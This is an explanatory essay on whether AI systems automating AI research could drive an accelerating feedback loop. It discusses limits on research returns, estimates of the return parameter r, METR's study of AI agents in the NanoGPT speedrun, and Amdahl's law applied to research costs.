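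Whether data is an intrinsic or an extrinsic limit depends on how developers obtain it. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same large collection of web pages. Choosing better pages is a technique whose gains shrink as the selection approaches the best one possible, so its limit is intrinsic. A new supply of good text would be an extrinsic input, as are the examples and exercises that AI companies buy from human experts. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have yearly revenue of around $1 billion.

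AI can also produce some of its own data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the answer and learn from the result. But Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, argues more generally that a system cannot collect data purely by itself, because it has to interact with whatever it is learning about.

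Ho and colleagues offer a reason to worry less about data. Cunningham and colleagues report that Ho's team found most algorithmic progress to be "data-augmenting", meaning that better algorithms can get more out of the same data. If algorithms double the value of each page of text, a fixed stock of text becomes twice as useful, and the feedback loop eases its own data limit. Millidge's claim weakens this argument. If better text produced part of the measured gain, researchers may have mistaken an improvement in the data for an improvement in how well models learn from it. The gain would then slow once developers had used the best text available.

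Automated researchers could still speed up work on data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much past progress came from changes that automated researchers could simply test by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. This would help developers find the best selection sooner, but it would not increase the amount of text available.

### Researchers who duplicate each other's work

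Progress per researcher can also fall because too many researchers work at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) compares research with producing goods. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least do the same things twice and sell twice as many goods. If two research teams do the same work, the second result is mostly worthless, because any number of people can use the first.

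The growth equation accounts for duplication through λ. The opening example left it out: 2,000 researchers with ample supplies could make twice as much progress as 1,000. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The 2,000 researchers would achieve about 30 percent instead of 40, even if improvements were no harder to find and no outside input was scarce. Duplication can therefore look like a mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic limits.

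Chan and colleagues list both duplicated work and the loss of easy improvements under diminishing returns. If a laboratory cuts its workforce back to 1,000, duplication falls at once and progress per researcher recovers, but the cut does not bring back easy improvements already made. Duplication is therefore not an intrinsic limit in the sense used here, although it does lower r.

A lack of good coordination could count as an extrinsic limit. Trammell describes the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a missing parameter in models of technological development. If AI systems learn to organise research better as they become more numerous, the feedback loop itself supplies part of the missing coordination. Otherwise, much of the growing workforce may repeat work others have already done.

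### Where to draw the boundary

Whether a limit is intrinsic or external depends on what one includes in the loop. Chips are an external input to a loop that improves only software. If the loop also includes designing and manufacturing chips, the difficulty of designing a better chip becomes an intrinsic limit.

Burtsev's model of several laboratories shows that where the boundary is drawn can also change whether a loop is above or below the threshold. Suppose a 1 percent gain in one laboratory's capability later produces another 0.7 percent at the same laboratory and 0.4 percent at a rival that learns from its work, and that a gain at the rival has the same effects on itself and on the first laboratory. Each laboratory's own loop has a reproduction number of 0.7, so its gains would fade without ideas from outside. For the two laboratories together, the number is 1.1, so the gains grow as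 they pass back and forth.

Limits inside a technology and limits outside it call for different remedies. A laboratory that lacks chips can buy more or look for methods that need fewer. If the technology itself is running out of improvements, more chips and staff can keep progress going for a while, but each further gain costs more. A lasting recovery requires a new approach with more room for improvement. The distinction also matters to governments. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if algorithmic gains depend on scale, limits on energy, chips or the size of training runs could also slow the progress of algorithms.

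The two kinds of limit also look different in data. With an extrinsic limit, progress depends mainly on the scarce input, so a laboratory short of chips progresses faster with more chips but hardly any faster with more researchers. With an intrinsic limit, progress per unit of effort falls even when all the inputs grow together.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to look for scarce inputs. AI companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. Suppose the answers are 10 percent, 15 percent and 50 percent. The much larger third figure would mean that each input limits the other. Doubling both would still not double progress, which would also suggest that some work is duplicated, with λ at about 0.6.

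Researchers could not estimate β from a single survey, because all three answers describe the same level of technology. They need to compare how much progress a given effort produces as the technology improves over several years. Cunningham and colleagues found estimates of several companies' spending on research computing, but no record of how total research spending has changed over time.

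## Why each improvement is harder to find than the last

In the growth equation, β measures how fast improvement gets harder. There are three common explanations for why it gets harder: people find the easy improvements first, some quantities have a ceiling, and complicated systems are harder to change than simple ones. But earlier discoveries can also make research easier, so β is positive only if the obstacles outweigh this help.

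### Easy improvements come first

A research team can find the easy improvements first without knowing which ones they are. If some ideas take a week to work out and others take ten years, a team that tries many at once will finish the one-week ideas long before the rest. The remaining ideas are harder on average than those it started with.

Eth and Davidson argue in an appendix to their article for Forethought that if a field contains many independent problems, some thousands of times harder than others, each doubling of total effort can solve roughly the same number of problems. Suppose that five improvements to an algorithm take one person-year each, five more take two person-years each, another five take four, and so on. Each improvement makes the algorithm 15 percent more efficient, so five of them double its efficiency. The first doubling takes 5 person-years, the second 10 and the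 third 20. Each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, which corresponds to r = 1.

The value of r also depends on how much each improvement raises efficiency. If each one raised it by 32 percent, every five improvements would quadruple efficiency, and r would be about 2. If each one raised it by 7 percent, r would be about 0.5. Two fields can therefore run out of easy ideas at the same pace, even though only one could support an accelerating loop.

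The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows which improvements came first in practice. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the speedrun, while most of the others applied or adapted existing techniques. A third of the later records used ideas invented for the speedrun.

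Existing ideas that contestants used unchanged made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3 times faster, and inventions made it 1.6 times faster. Multiplied together, these factors give the total speed-up of about 31 times. Difficulty does not fully explain the order in which improvements came, because as early as the third record, contestants introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a network during training that developers of much larger models later adopted.

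### Ceilings

Gains shrink as performance approaches a ceiling, even if every project takes the same effort. The code in the earlier example runs at 50 percent of its chip's peak speed. Suppose each project removes half of the remaining waste. The first raises the code to 75 percent of peak speed, a gain of 50 percent. The second reaches 87.5 percent, a gain of 17 percent, and the third reaches about 94 percent, a gain of 7 percent. Later gains keep shrinking towards zero.

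Near a ceiling, r falls towards zero. Eth and Davidson expect this to happen eventually to AI software on a fixed set of chips, but they see no good reason to place the limit just above the first AI systems that can automate AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not necessarily the most intelligent one possible. Training those first systems will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, though not necessarily by improving current methods.

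Some algorithms may already be close to their limits. Eth and Davidson cite a study of many classes of algorithm over several decades. On large problems, nearly half the classes had hardly become more efficient, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year. The slow classes may have started near their limits, but they may also have attracted little research.

### The complexity brake

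Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder, an effect he called the "complexity brake". AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies the idea to language models in his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*.

Complexity can slow research even when good ideas remain plentiful. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and a system with 20 parts has 190. A simple change to one part may therefore need many more tests in the larger system. Faults also become harder to notice. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants didn't notice for months that one of the program's settings had no effect, until an AI system called Station found the fault.

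The passage Lambert quotes on Allen's argument supports it with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has declined since. This is weak evidence, because changes in patent law can alter the number of patents even when research stays the same (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). A count also gives a minor patent as much weight as a major one.

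In the shorter training that follows a language model's first stage, Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the challenge lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other tasks. AI agents can already improve a single score, but he thinks the best researchers excel at making many ideas work together. He therefore expects AI progress to be closer to linear than exponential. His view rests on experience rather than measurement. Station's discovery also suggests that AI can help people manage complexity.

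### Discoveries that help later research

In AI, a more efficient algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can test more ideas on the same chips. If effects like this outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements, β would be negative, and a research staff of fixed size could make progress at an increasing rate.

METR (2026) interviewed two of the most successful contestants for a second study of NanoGPT. Both said their tools and intuition had improved with practice, but good ideas had become scarcer. Neither thought that finding an improvement had become quicker.

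Broader economic research suggests that, on balance, improvements get harder to find. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Neves and Sequeira, which pooled independent estimates and found weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. For particular technologies and countries, estimates can show returns diminishing much more steeply.

### Research productivity in the wider economy

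The best-known evidence is the 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of a technology with the amount of research behind it. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, keeping up the same rate of progress took substantially more research labour over time in each of the fields of computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

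For the United States as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors measured progress by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. To measure research effort, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing total investment in intellectual property by a typical researcher's pay. They approximated that pay with the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

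Erdil and colleagues calculate from these data that productivity grew 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew 5.15 percent a year. At those rates, research effort increased nearly 30-fold, but productivity only about 2.5-fold. If productivity had grown at a constant rate, the same research effort would have produced about a thirtieth as much growth in 2014 as in 1948. Bloom and his co-authors estimate r at about 0.32, assuming that doubling research effort at any given moment doubles the rate of progress (λ = 1). Each doubling of productivity would then take eight to nine times as much research as the one before.

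An industry in which ideas get harder to find can still have an r far above 1. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's earlier estimate that r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware and was about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be somewhat too high. If r is 5, each doubling takes only about 15 percent more research than the last. Chip research has become much less productive per researcher mainly because the technology has doubled so many times.

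The figures for the whole economy are less certain than they look. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder problems. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating them, the 66 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. When they fitted the growth equation to 100 random resamples of the data, the best fit had a negative λ in six of them, which would mean that extra research slows progress.

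Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data alone provide only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all. They think readers who already believe it does can rely on the estimate of r and on the finding that ideas get harder to find. Their own fit gives an r of about 0.25 if λ is positive.

The choice of industries may also matter. Bloom and his co-authors could study only industries where they found data on both progress and the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light because it depended on many kinds of research, including work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

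### Estimates of r for software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In computer vision, which teaches computers to interpret images, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of people who had published on the subject. Their figures imply that this number doubled about every 13 months, which gives an r of about 1.45.

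This shortcut works if efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, because efficiency then grows λ ÷ β times as fast as effort. Otherwise, it can fail badly. Suppose a laboratory employs exactly 100 researchers for ten years. Its algorithms keep improving but its research effort does not grow, so the division would give an infinite r, even though the improvements may be getting slower every year.

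Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, a free chess program, to demonstrate the problem. Its developers test thousands of changes by making versions of the program play each other. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year, while the number of tests per day grew by 23 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

They then fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, so r is about 0.83, with a margin of error that extends slightly above 1. The simple division gave a value almost three times as high, above the threshold of 1.

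Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other fields. They started with a wide range of possible values for λ and β, which gave a 90 percent range for r of about 0.03 to 38. They then gave more weight to the values that fitted the observed rate. The table compares their results with simple division. The range for chess is an approximation from its standard error.

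| Field | Period | Simple division | Fitted r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solving logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.2–3.1 |

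All but one of the ranges include 1, so those fields could fall on either side of the threshold. The exception, solving logical formulas, has some of the weakest evidence on progress. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the usual doubling time for hardware with one paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Eth and Davidson give most weight to the computer-vision estimate, because that field is closest to current AI. They then adjust it for improvements it leaves out, using judgement rather than measurements. Better prompts, tools and additional training add to the gains from better training algorithms, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities might raise it by another factor of two, because efficiency measurements do not fully capture them. Allowing for uncertainty, they arrive at an r of roughly 1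 to 4. They also use judgement to reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for a loop with a fixed number of chips, since past researchers had more computing power every year.

Chan and colleagues cite a newer analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed at this level and nothing else held the research back. They stress that the estimates rely on limited data and simplified models.

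### Weaknesses of the estimates

Rising computing power is a particularly serious problem for these estimates because a count of researchers leaves out the extra chips that computer-vision researchers had to experiment with each year. If their computing power doubled every six months, and people and computing power each had an elasticity of 0.5 in research effort, effort would have doubled about every eight months instead of every 13. Because efficiency doubled every nine months, r would be about 0.9 instead of 1.45.

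Growing computing power may also have kept some improvements easy to find by letting researchers test algorithms that they couldn't have tested before. Eth and Davidson note that a loop running on a fixed set of chips wouldn't have this source of easy improvements, so its returns might diminish much faster than in the past.

A count of researchers is also only a rough measure of human effort. Newcomers may be less productive than the people already in a field, or may work in it only part of the time. The count also depends on where the field's boundaries are drawn, especially when the field is new. If a new specialty grows from 100 people to 400 while the wider field grows from 10,000 to 12,000, the increase is 300 percent by the first count and 20 percent by the second. Useful ideas may come from either group.

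Rapid progress can also attract researchers to a field, which can make the number of researchers look more important to progress than it is. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this in the chess data but did not find one. They treat their other software estimates as tentative, because one average rate of progress is not enough to test whether the growth equation describes a field at all.

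### The apple-picking model

The estimates so far describe research by people, but AI systems might find some kinds of improvement easily and others not at all. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, and a robot can reach only the 20 on the lowest branches. It picks these quickly and cheaply. A second robot of the same kind would then add nothing to the harvest, even if the first was cheaper than a person, while a person with a ladder could keep picking. A taller robot could reach more apples, but only up to its own limit.

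Now suppose people have already picked half the apples, high and low alike. The robot can reach only 10 apples instead of 20, but people take about twice as long to find each remaining apple, so the robot still saves them about as much time as before. If another robot has already picked the tree, the new one saves them no time.

METR draws three predictions for AI research from the model. Agents should do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. Their performance relative to people should not depend on how much human work has already gone into the problem, but it should fall if other agents have already worked on it.

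### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

METR's second study gave AI agents a program that contestants had already improved many times. Six AI models each started from the 78th record, which trained the network in about 86 seconds. They could change the program and test it on up to 32 chips. Each attempt lasted up to five days and cost METR up to $10,000 for the model and the chips. METR then reran the agents' programs many times, because small differences in training time can result from chance.

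For comparison, METR estimated what the same improvements would cost with human labour. The two contestants it interviewed remembered spending about 140 hours on six records, which together reduced the training time by 9.8 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, and raised its estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. Overall, METR estimated that each 1 percent improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

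The cost of each 1 percent improvement stayed stable as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The earliest records cost much less, about $200 per 1 percent, but they mostly used techniques that other researchers had already paid to develop. Taken at face value, the stable cost would mean β was close to zero while the program doubled in speed.

METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The data are also too rough to rule out a moderate β. If λ were 1 and r were 1.5, the work needed for each 1 percent improvement would rise by about 59 percent during one doubling. An increase of that size could easily be missed, because the AI model's estimates of working time only weakly matched the times contestants remembered.

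METR's checks showed that the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had made no real progress. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. METR also calculated what it calls the *expenditure horizon*, the amount a model could spend before people would have achieved more with the same money. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

The newer agents kept finding improvements as they spent more, but each doubling of spending brought roughly the same gain. An agent that gained 0.2 percent as its spending rose from $1,000 to $2,000 would gain about the same as it rose from $4,000 to $8,000. At METR's estimated rate, people would gain 0.4 percent for every $1,000 spent. By the end of its attempt, Opus 4.8 had achieved about as much as $3,750 of human work.

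The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would rise to $14,400 if people needed $10,000 for a 1 percent improvement, and fall to $120 if they needed only $1,000. The agents' costs also include the chips, while the human costs do not, which makes the agents look worse by comparison. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs. METR thinks a better setup would make the agents cheaper but probably would not raise their largest gains.

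The agents did find useful changes. GPT-5.5 studied the timing of each training step and rewrote the code that loads the data, which made the program about 0.4 percent faster. The speedrun's maintainer liked this change best. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the required accuracy, worked only because the agents had tailored them to the contest's target. The maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models.

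These results fit the prediction that agents fall behind people on large budgets, but they do not test the model's other predictions. To test those, METR would need to compare starting points with different histories of human and AI work. It tried an older record, but information in the AI models' training data contaminated the test. The 78th record already included some improvements by AI agents, which may have left fewer easy ones for the new agents to find. METR also cannot tell whether AI companies have trained their models on NanoGPT.

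### Applying the estimates to research by machines

The historical estimates of r are most relevant to AI systems that can do everything human researchers do. Such systems would face the same remaining problems, so improvements might be about as hard to find. But λ could still differ. Interconnects points out that thousands of copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. If the copies duplicate more work than people do, λ and r will both be lower.

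The estimates also measure a slightly different kind of progress from the one a software loop needs. The computer-vision data track the computing power needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers that fit on a fixed set of chips depends on the computing power needed to run a model. Eth and Davidson expect these two kinds of efficiency to improve at similar rates for language models, but a breakthrough in training won't necessarily make the finished model more efficient to run.

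Computer vision efficiency doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022. An AI loop would start after those improvements, and r could be lower for the doublings that follow. So even an r well above 1 in the historical data would not show how long an acceleration could last.

Estimates of r based on human research may be too optimistic for agents that can find only some kinds of improvement. The NanoGPT agents made smaller and smaller gains on a problem where people were still making steady progress. But one contest isn't enough to estimate r for all AI research, and METR tested agents working alone. People and agents might achieve more together than separately if the agents made routine changes while people concentrated on harder ideas.

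METR expects agents to eventually outperform people at every level of spending on such problems. The expenditure horizon would then no longer exist, because people would not catch up at any budget. Researchers could instead measure how much more efficient an algorithm becomes as agents spend more on it, and use those results to estimate the returns to machine research.

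## Amdahl's law, from computing time to cost shares

Even if AI systems kept finding improvements easily, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and, at least for now, for people to judge the results. Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much a whole process can improve when only part of it does. It began as an argument about how to build faster computers.

### Amdahl's case against many processors

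In the 1960s, many engineers thought single computers were close to their limits and that further progress would come from connecting many processors to work on the same problem. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, disagreed. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", such as moving and organising data, and that this fraction had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping steps apparently had to run one after another, so extra processors could not share them.

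Amdahl thought a specialised computer might halve the housekeeping, but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of one processor, however many processors it had. He did not show the calculation, but halving the housekeeping from 40 to 20 percent of the original work would leave a job taking at least a fifth of its original time, so it could run at most five times as fast.

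Processors that work together also slow each other down. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would need 2.2 times as much hardware as a single processor, because of the extra switches, but would do only 1.8 times as much work, because each would sometimes have to wait while the other used the memory.

His paper contains no equations, but the formula now known as Amdahl's law follows from adding up the times that the parts of a program take. Suppose a program takes 60 minutes on one processor, and 48 of those minutes go to work that can be split among several processors. Ten processors finish that work in 4.8 minutes, but the rest still takes 12 minutes, so the program takes 16.8 minutes and is about 3.6 times as fast. A hundred processors make it 4.8 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 5 times as fast.

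In general, let the original time be 1, and let s be the share of it that becomes k times faster:

new time = s/k + (1 − s)

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s/k + 1 − s)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − s).

### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times on a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid. Work that the processors could not share took up 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. If this work had taken the same share of the time on a single processor, Amdahl's formula would have allowed speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 times.

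Gustafson's explanation was that people rarely run the same problem on a bigger machine. Scientists with more processors make their simulations more detailed and let them run for about as long as before. The extra detail adds work that the processors can share, while unshared steps, such as loading the program, take about as long as they did for the smaller problem.

For example, suppose a simulation takes 100 minutes on 1,024 processors, and half a minute of that is work for one processor alone. A single processor would need the same half-minute plus 99.5 × 1,024 minutes for the rest, or almost 71 days in total. The speed-up is about 1,019 times. If s is the share of the large machine's time that goes to shared work, and N is the number of processors, Gustafson's formula is:

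scaled speed-up = (1 − s) + s × N

The two formulas are consistent. Half a minute is 0.0005 percent of 71 days, and with that percentage Amdahl's formula also gives 1,019. Gustafson objected to the assumption that the problem stays the same size.

His reply applies to some AI research. A laboratory with faster programming might test a hundred ideas in the time it used to take to test ten. But enlarging the problem in this way helps only if the slow part of the work does not grow with it. If a person must spend an hour judging each experiment, a hundred experiments take a hundred hours of judgement, and Amdahl's limit applies again.

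### The same law for a budget

The formula also works for money if research needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million, and each project costs $300,000 for programming and $700,000 for everything else. It can afford ten projects. If programming becomes k times cheaper and other prices stay the same, the number of projects it can afford is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (0.3/k + 0.7)

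This is Amdahl's formula with a cost share of 0.3 in place of a share of time. The table shows what happens as programming gets cheaper.

| Programming becomes | Cost of a project | Research on the same budget | Programming's share of costs | Gain from halving its price again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheaper | $1,000,000 | 1.00 | 30% | 18% |
| 2 times cheaper | $850,000 | 1.18 | 18% | 10% |
| 10 times cheaper | $730,000 | 1.37 | 4% | 2% |
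| 100 times cheaper | $703,000 | 1.42 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Free | $700,000 | 1.43 | 0% | 0% |

Once programming costs a tenth as much, it accounts for only $30,000 of a $730,000 project. Halving that cost saves just $15,000. The programming tools may be improving as fast as ever, but each improvement applies to a smaller part of the budget.

The table assumes that the laboratory can buy up to 43 percent more of everything else at the old prices. This may be reasonable for one small laboratory. But if every AI company wants more chips at once and the factories cannot supply them, chip prices will rise and research will grow by less than the formula implies. If research requires its inputs in fixed proportions and no extra chips are available, cheaper programming would not increase the industry's research.

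The same ceiling can apply when inputs are not in fixed proportions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cite a result by the economist Charles Jones that fully automating tasks that account for a share s of spending multiplies output by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s). They show that the ceiling depends on how easily the automated work can replace human effort.

### Why a cost share equals an elasticity

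An input's share of costs is enough to predict how a small improvement in that input will affect research, however easily one input can replace another. Cunningham and colleagues prove this assuming that the laboratory buys its research effort as cheaply as possible and that 1 percent more of every input gives 1 percent more research effort.

If the laboratory minimises its costs, the last dollar it spends on each input must add the same amount of research. If a dollar spent on chips added more than a dollar spent on staff, the laboratory could move money from staff to chips and do the same research for less. The price of each input is therefore proportional to its marginal product, the extra research effort from one more unit of it:

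price of an input = μ × its marginal product

Here μ (mu) is the cost of one more unit of research effort, which is the same for every input.

The second assumption, which economists call constant returns to scale, makes the contributions of the inputs add up to the whole. Each contribution is the marginal product multiplied by the quantity of the input, and their sum is total research effort, R. Multiplying every contribution by μ turns it into the amount the laboratory spends on that input, so the cost share is:

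cost share = (μ × marginal product × quantity) ÷ (μ × R) = marginal product × quantity ÷ R

The right-hand side is the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. To see why, suppose a laboratory spends $3 million on staff and $7 million on computing. Buying 1 percent more of both costs $100,000 and adds 1 percent to its research effort. Since every extra dollar adds the same amount, the $30,000 for staff adds 0.3 percent and the $70,000 for computing adds 0.7 percent.

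Returns can be constant here even though research teams often duplicate each other's work. R is only an index of effort, and the exponent λ in the growth equation already accounts for the lower returns to a larger effort.

Cost minimisation is a stronger assumption. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on chips and half on staff, but cannot buy as many chips as it wants at the current price. If the last dollar spent on chips adds twice as much research as the last dollar spent on staff, the elasticity for chips is two-thirds. Their cost share is only half, so it understates the importance of the scarce input.

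### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a similar result for a whole economy. If markets work efficiently, a small gain in one industry's productivity raises total output by that gain times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. For an industry whose sales equal 5 percent of GDP, a 1 percent gain in productivity raises total output by about 0.05 percent. Economists can therefore estimate the effect without knowing how other industries use that industry's products.

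The theorem fails if prices do not reflect the goods' marginal value, for example because of a monopoly or a shortage like the one in the chip example. It is also inaccurate for large improvements, because they change the shares.

In the laboratory example, programming has a cost share of 30 percent. If programming becomes 1.1 times cheaper, a constant share gives 1.1^0.3 times as much research, a gain of 2.9 percent, and Amdahl's formula gives a gain of 2.8 percent. But if programming becomes ten times cheaper, a constant share gives 10^0.3 times as much research, or roughly double, while Amdahl's formula gives a gain of only 37 percent. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2019 extension of Hulten's theorem by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, in which the effect of a large change depends on how easily inputs can replace each other.

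### Amdahl's law inside the loop

A feedback loop accelerates without outside help if r × m is greater than 1, where r is the return to research and m is the elasticity of research effort with respect to the technology. Cost shares provide an estimate of m. Suppose AI workers account for a share s of the cost of research effort, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the AI work that the same money buys. A 1 percent gain in efficiency then raises research effort by s percent, so m equals s and the condition becomes:

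r × s > 1

If r is 1.2, the loop accelerates only if AI supplies more than 83 percent of research effort, measured by cost. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range of central estimates, the threshold falls to 53 percent. If r is 1 or less, the loop cannot accelerate even if AI does all the research.

The relevant share is the share of total cost, not of tasks or lines of code. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code while most of the research budget still went to experiments and staff.

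Better algorithms can also make each AI worker more capable, which may be worth more than extra workers. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in the two elasticities that make up m. The rough values they quote imply that one doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth between one and two doublings of the AI workforce. With r = 1.2, the required cost share would then be between 43 and 85 percent. This range is very uncertain because the values come from separate studies of different tasks and generations of models.

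### Growth spurts

The share s also changes as AI improves. If AI work and the other inputs are complements, AI's share of the cost falls as its work gets cheaper, just as programming's share did. A loop can therefore start above the threshold and later drop below it.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that are both necessary for training a model. Their efficiencies are A1 and A2, and the cost of each process is the inverse of its efficiency. Because the costs add up, overall efficiency A follows this rule:

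1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If AI helps improve only the second process, a 1 percent gain in A2 raises A by a fraction of a percent equal to that process's share of total cost. This is Amdahl's law with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

In the following example, the first process uses 5 units of computing power and the second uses 95. Research on the second process follows the growth equation with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, so r is 2, and research effort is proportional to overall efficiency. Overall efficiency initially grows 50 percent a year.

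| Efficiency of second process | Its share of total cost | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.0 | 50% a year |
| 2 | 90% | 1.9 | 60% a year |
| 4 | 83% | 3.5 | 68% a year |
| 8 | 70% | 5.9 | 67% a year |
| 16 | 54% | 9.1 | 55% a year |
| 32 | 37% | 12.5 | 37% a year |
| 64 | 23% | 15.4 | 20% a year |

Overall growth speeds up at first and then slows sharply, which is the kind of growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Overall efficiency can never exceed 20 times its starting level, because the first process still costs 5 units.

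Overall growth starts to slow before r × s falls below 1. With r = 2, r × s reaches 1 when the second process's share drops to 50 percent, and the second process improves at a rising rate until then. But overall growth peaks when the share is about 78 percent, because each further gain in the second process adds less to the whole. The test r × s > 1 is therefore reliable only while the share is fairly stable. Data from the first half of a spurt could easily be mistaken for the start of a lasting acceleration.

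A new spurt can begin if AI learns to improve the first process. Learning new kinds of work can increase research much more than improving at familiar ones. In the budget example, once programming's share of costs has fallen to 4 percent, making it another ten times cheaper would increase research by only 4 percent. Suppose AI instead learns to do $400,000 of the remaining $700,000 of work, at first for the same price. AI's share of costs rises from 4 to 59 percent. If all of its work then becomes ten times cheaper, the cost of a project falls from $730,000 to $343,000, and research more than doubles.

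Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change works. For example, a test can quickly confirm that a change makes a finished model run faster, but the design of a new type of model is harder to check. They recommend recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI research, which could help show whether a spurt is likely to stall.

### Time that money cannot buy

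In the budget version of Amdahl's law, a laboratory can use the money it saves on programming to buy more of its other inputs, but it cannot always use that money to save time. Suppose a project takes 50 days, including a 10-day training run that has to finish before the researchers can choose the next step. Unlimited free AI labour could reduce the other 40 days to almost nothing, but the training run would still take 10 days, so the project could be at most five times as fast. The laboratory could run many projects side by side, as in Gustafson's argument, but this would not help a project that needs the results of the previous one.

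Trammell argues that standard growth models leave out such limits. In the growth equation with λ = 0.6, multiplying the number of researchers by a thousand makes progress 63 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes it about 4,000 times as fast. With enough researchers, the equation allows any speed. Trammell finds this implausible, since no number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

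He therefore makes the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work a variable in the model, under the name *parallelization technology*. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

effective effort = min(research inputs, capacity to use them in parallel)

If a laboratory can run a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000, running another million adds nothing. Anthropic's software for organising teams of AI agents is one of Trammell's examples of a technology that raises the number a laboratory can usefully coordinate. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the factory would be another, because engineers could test many changes in it at once.

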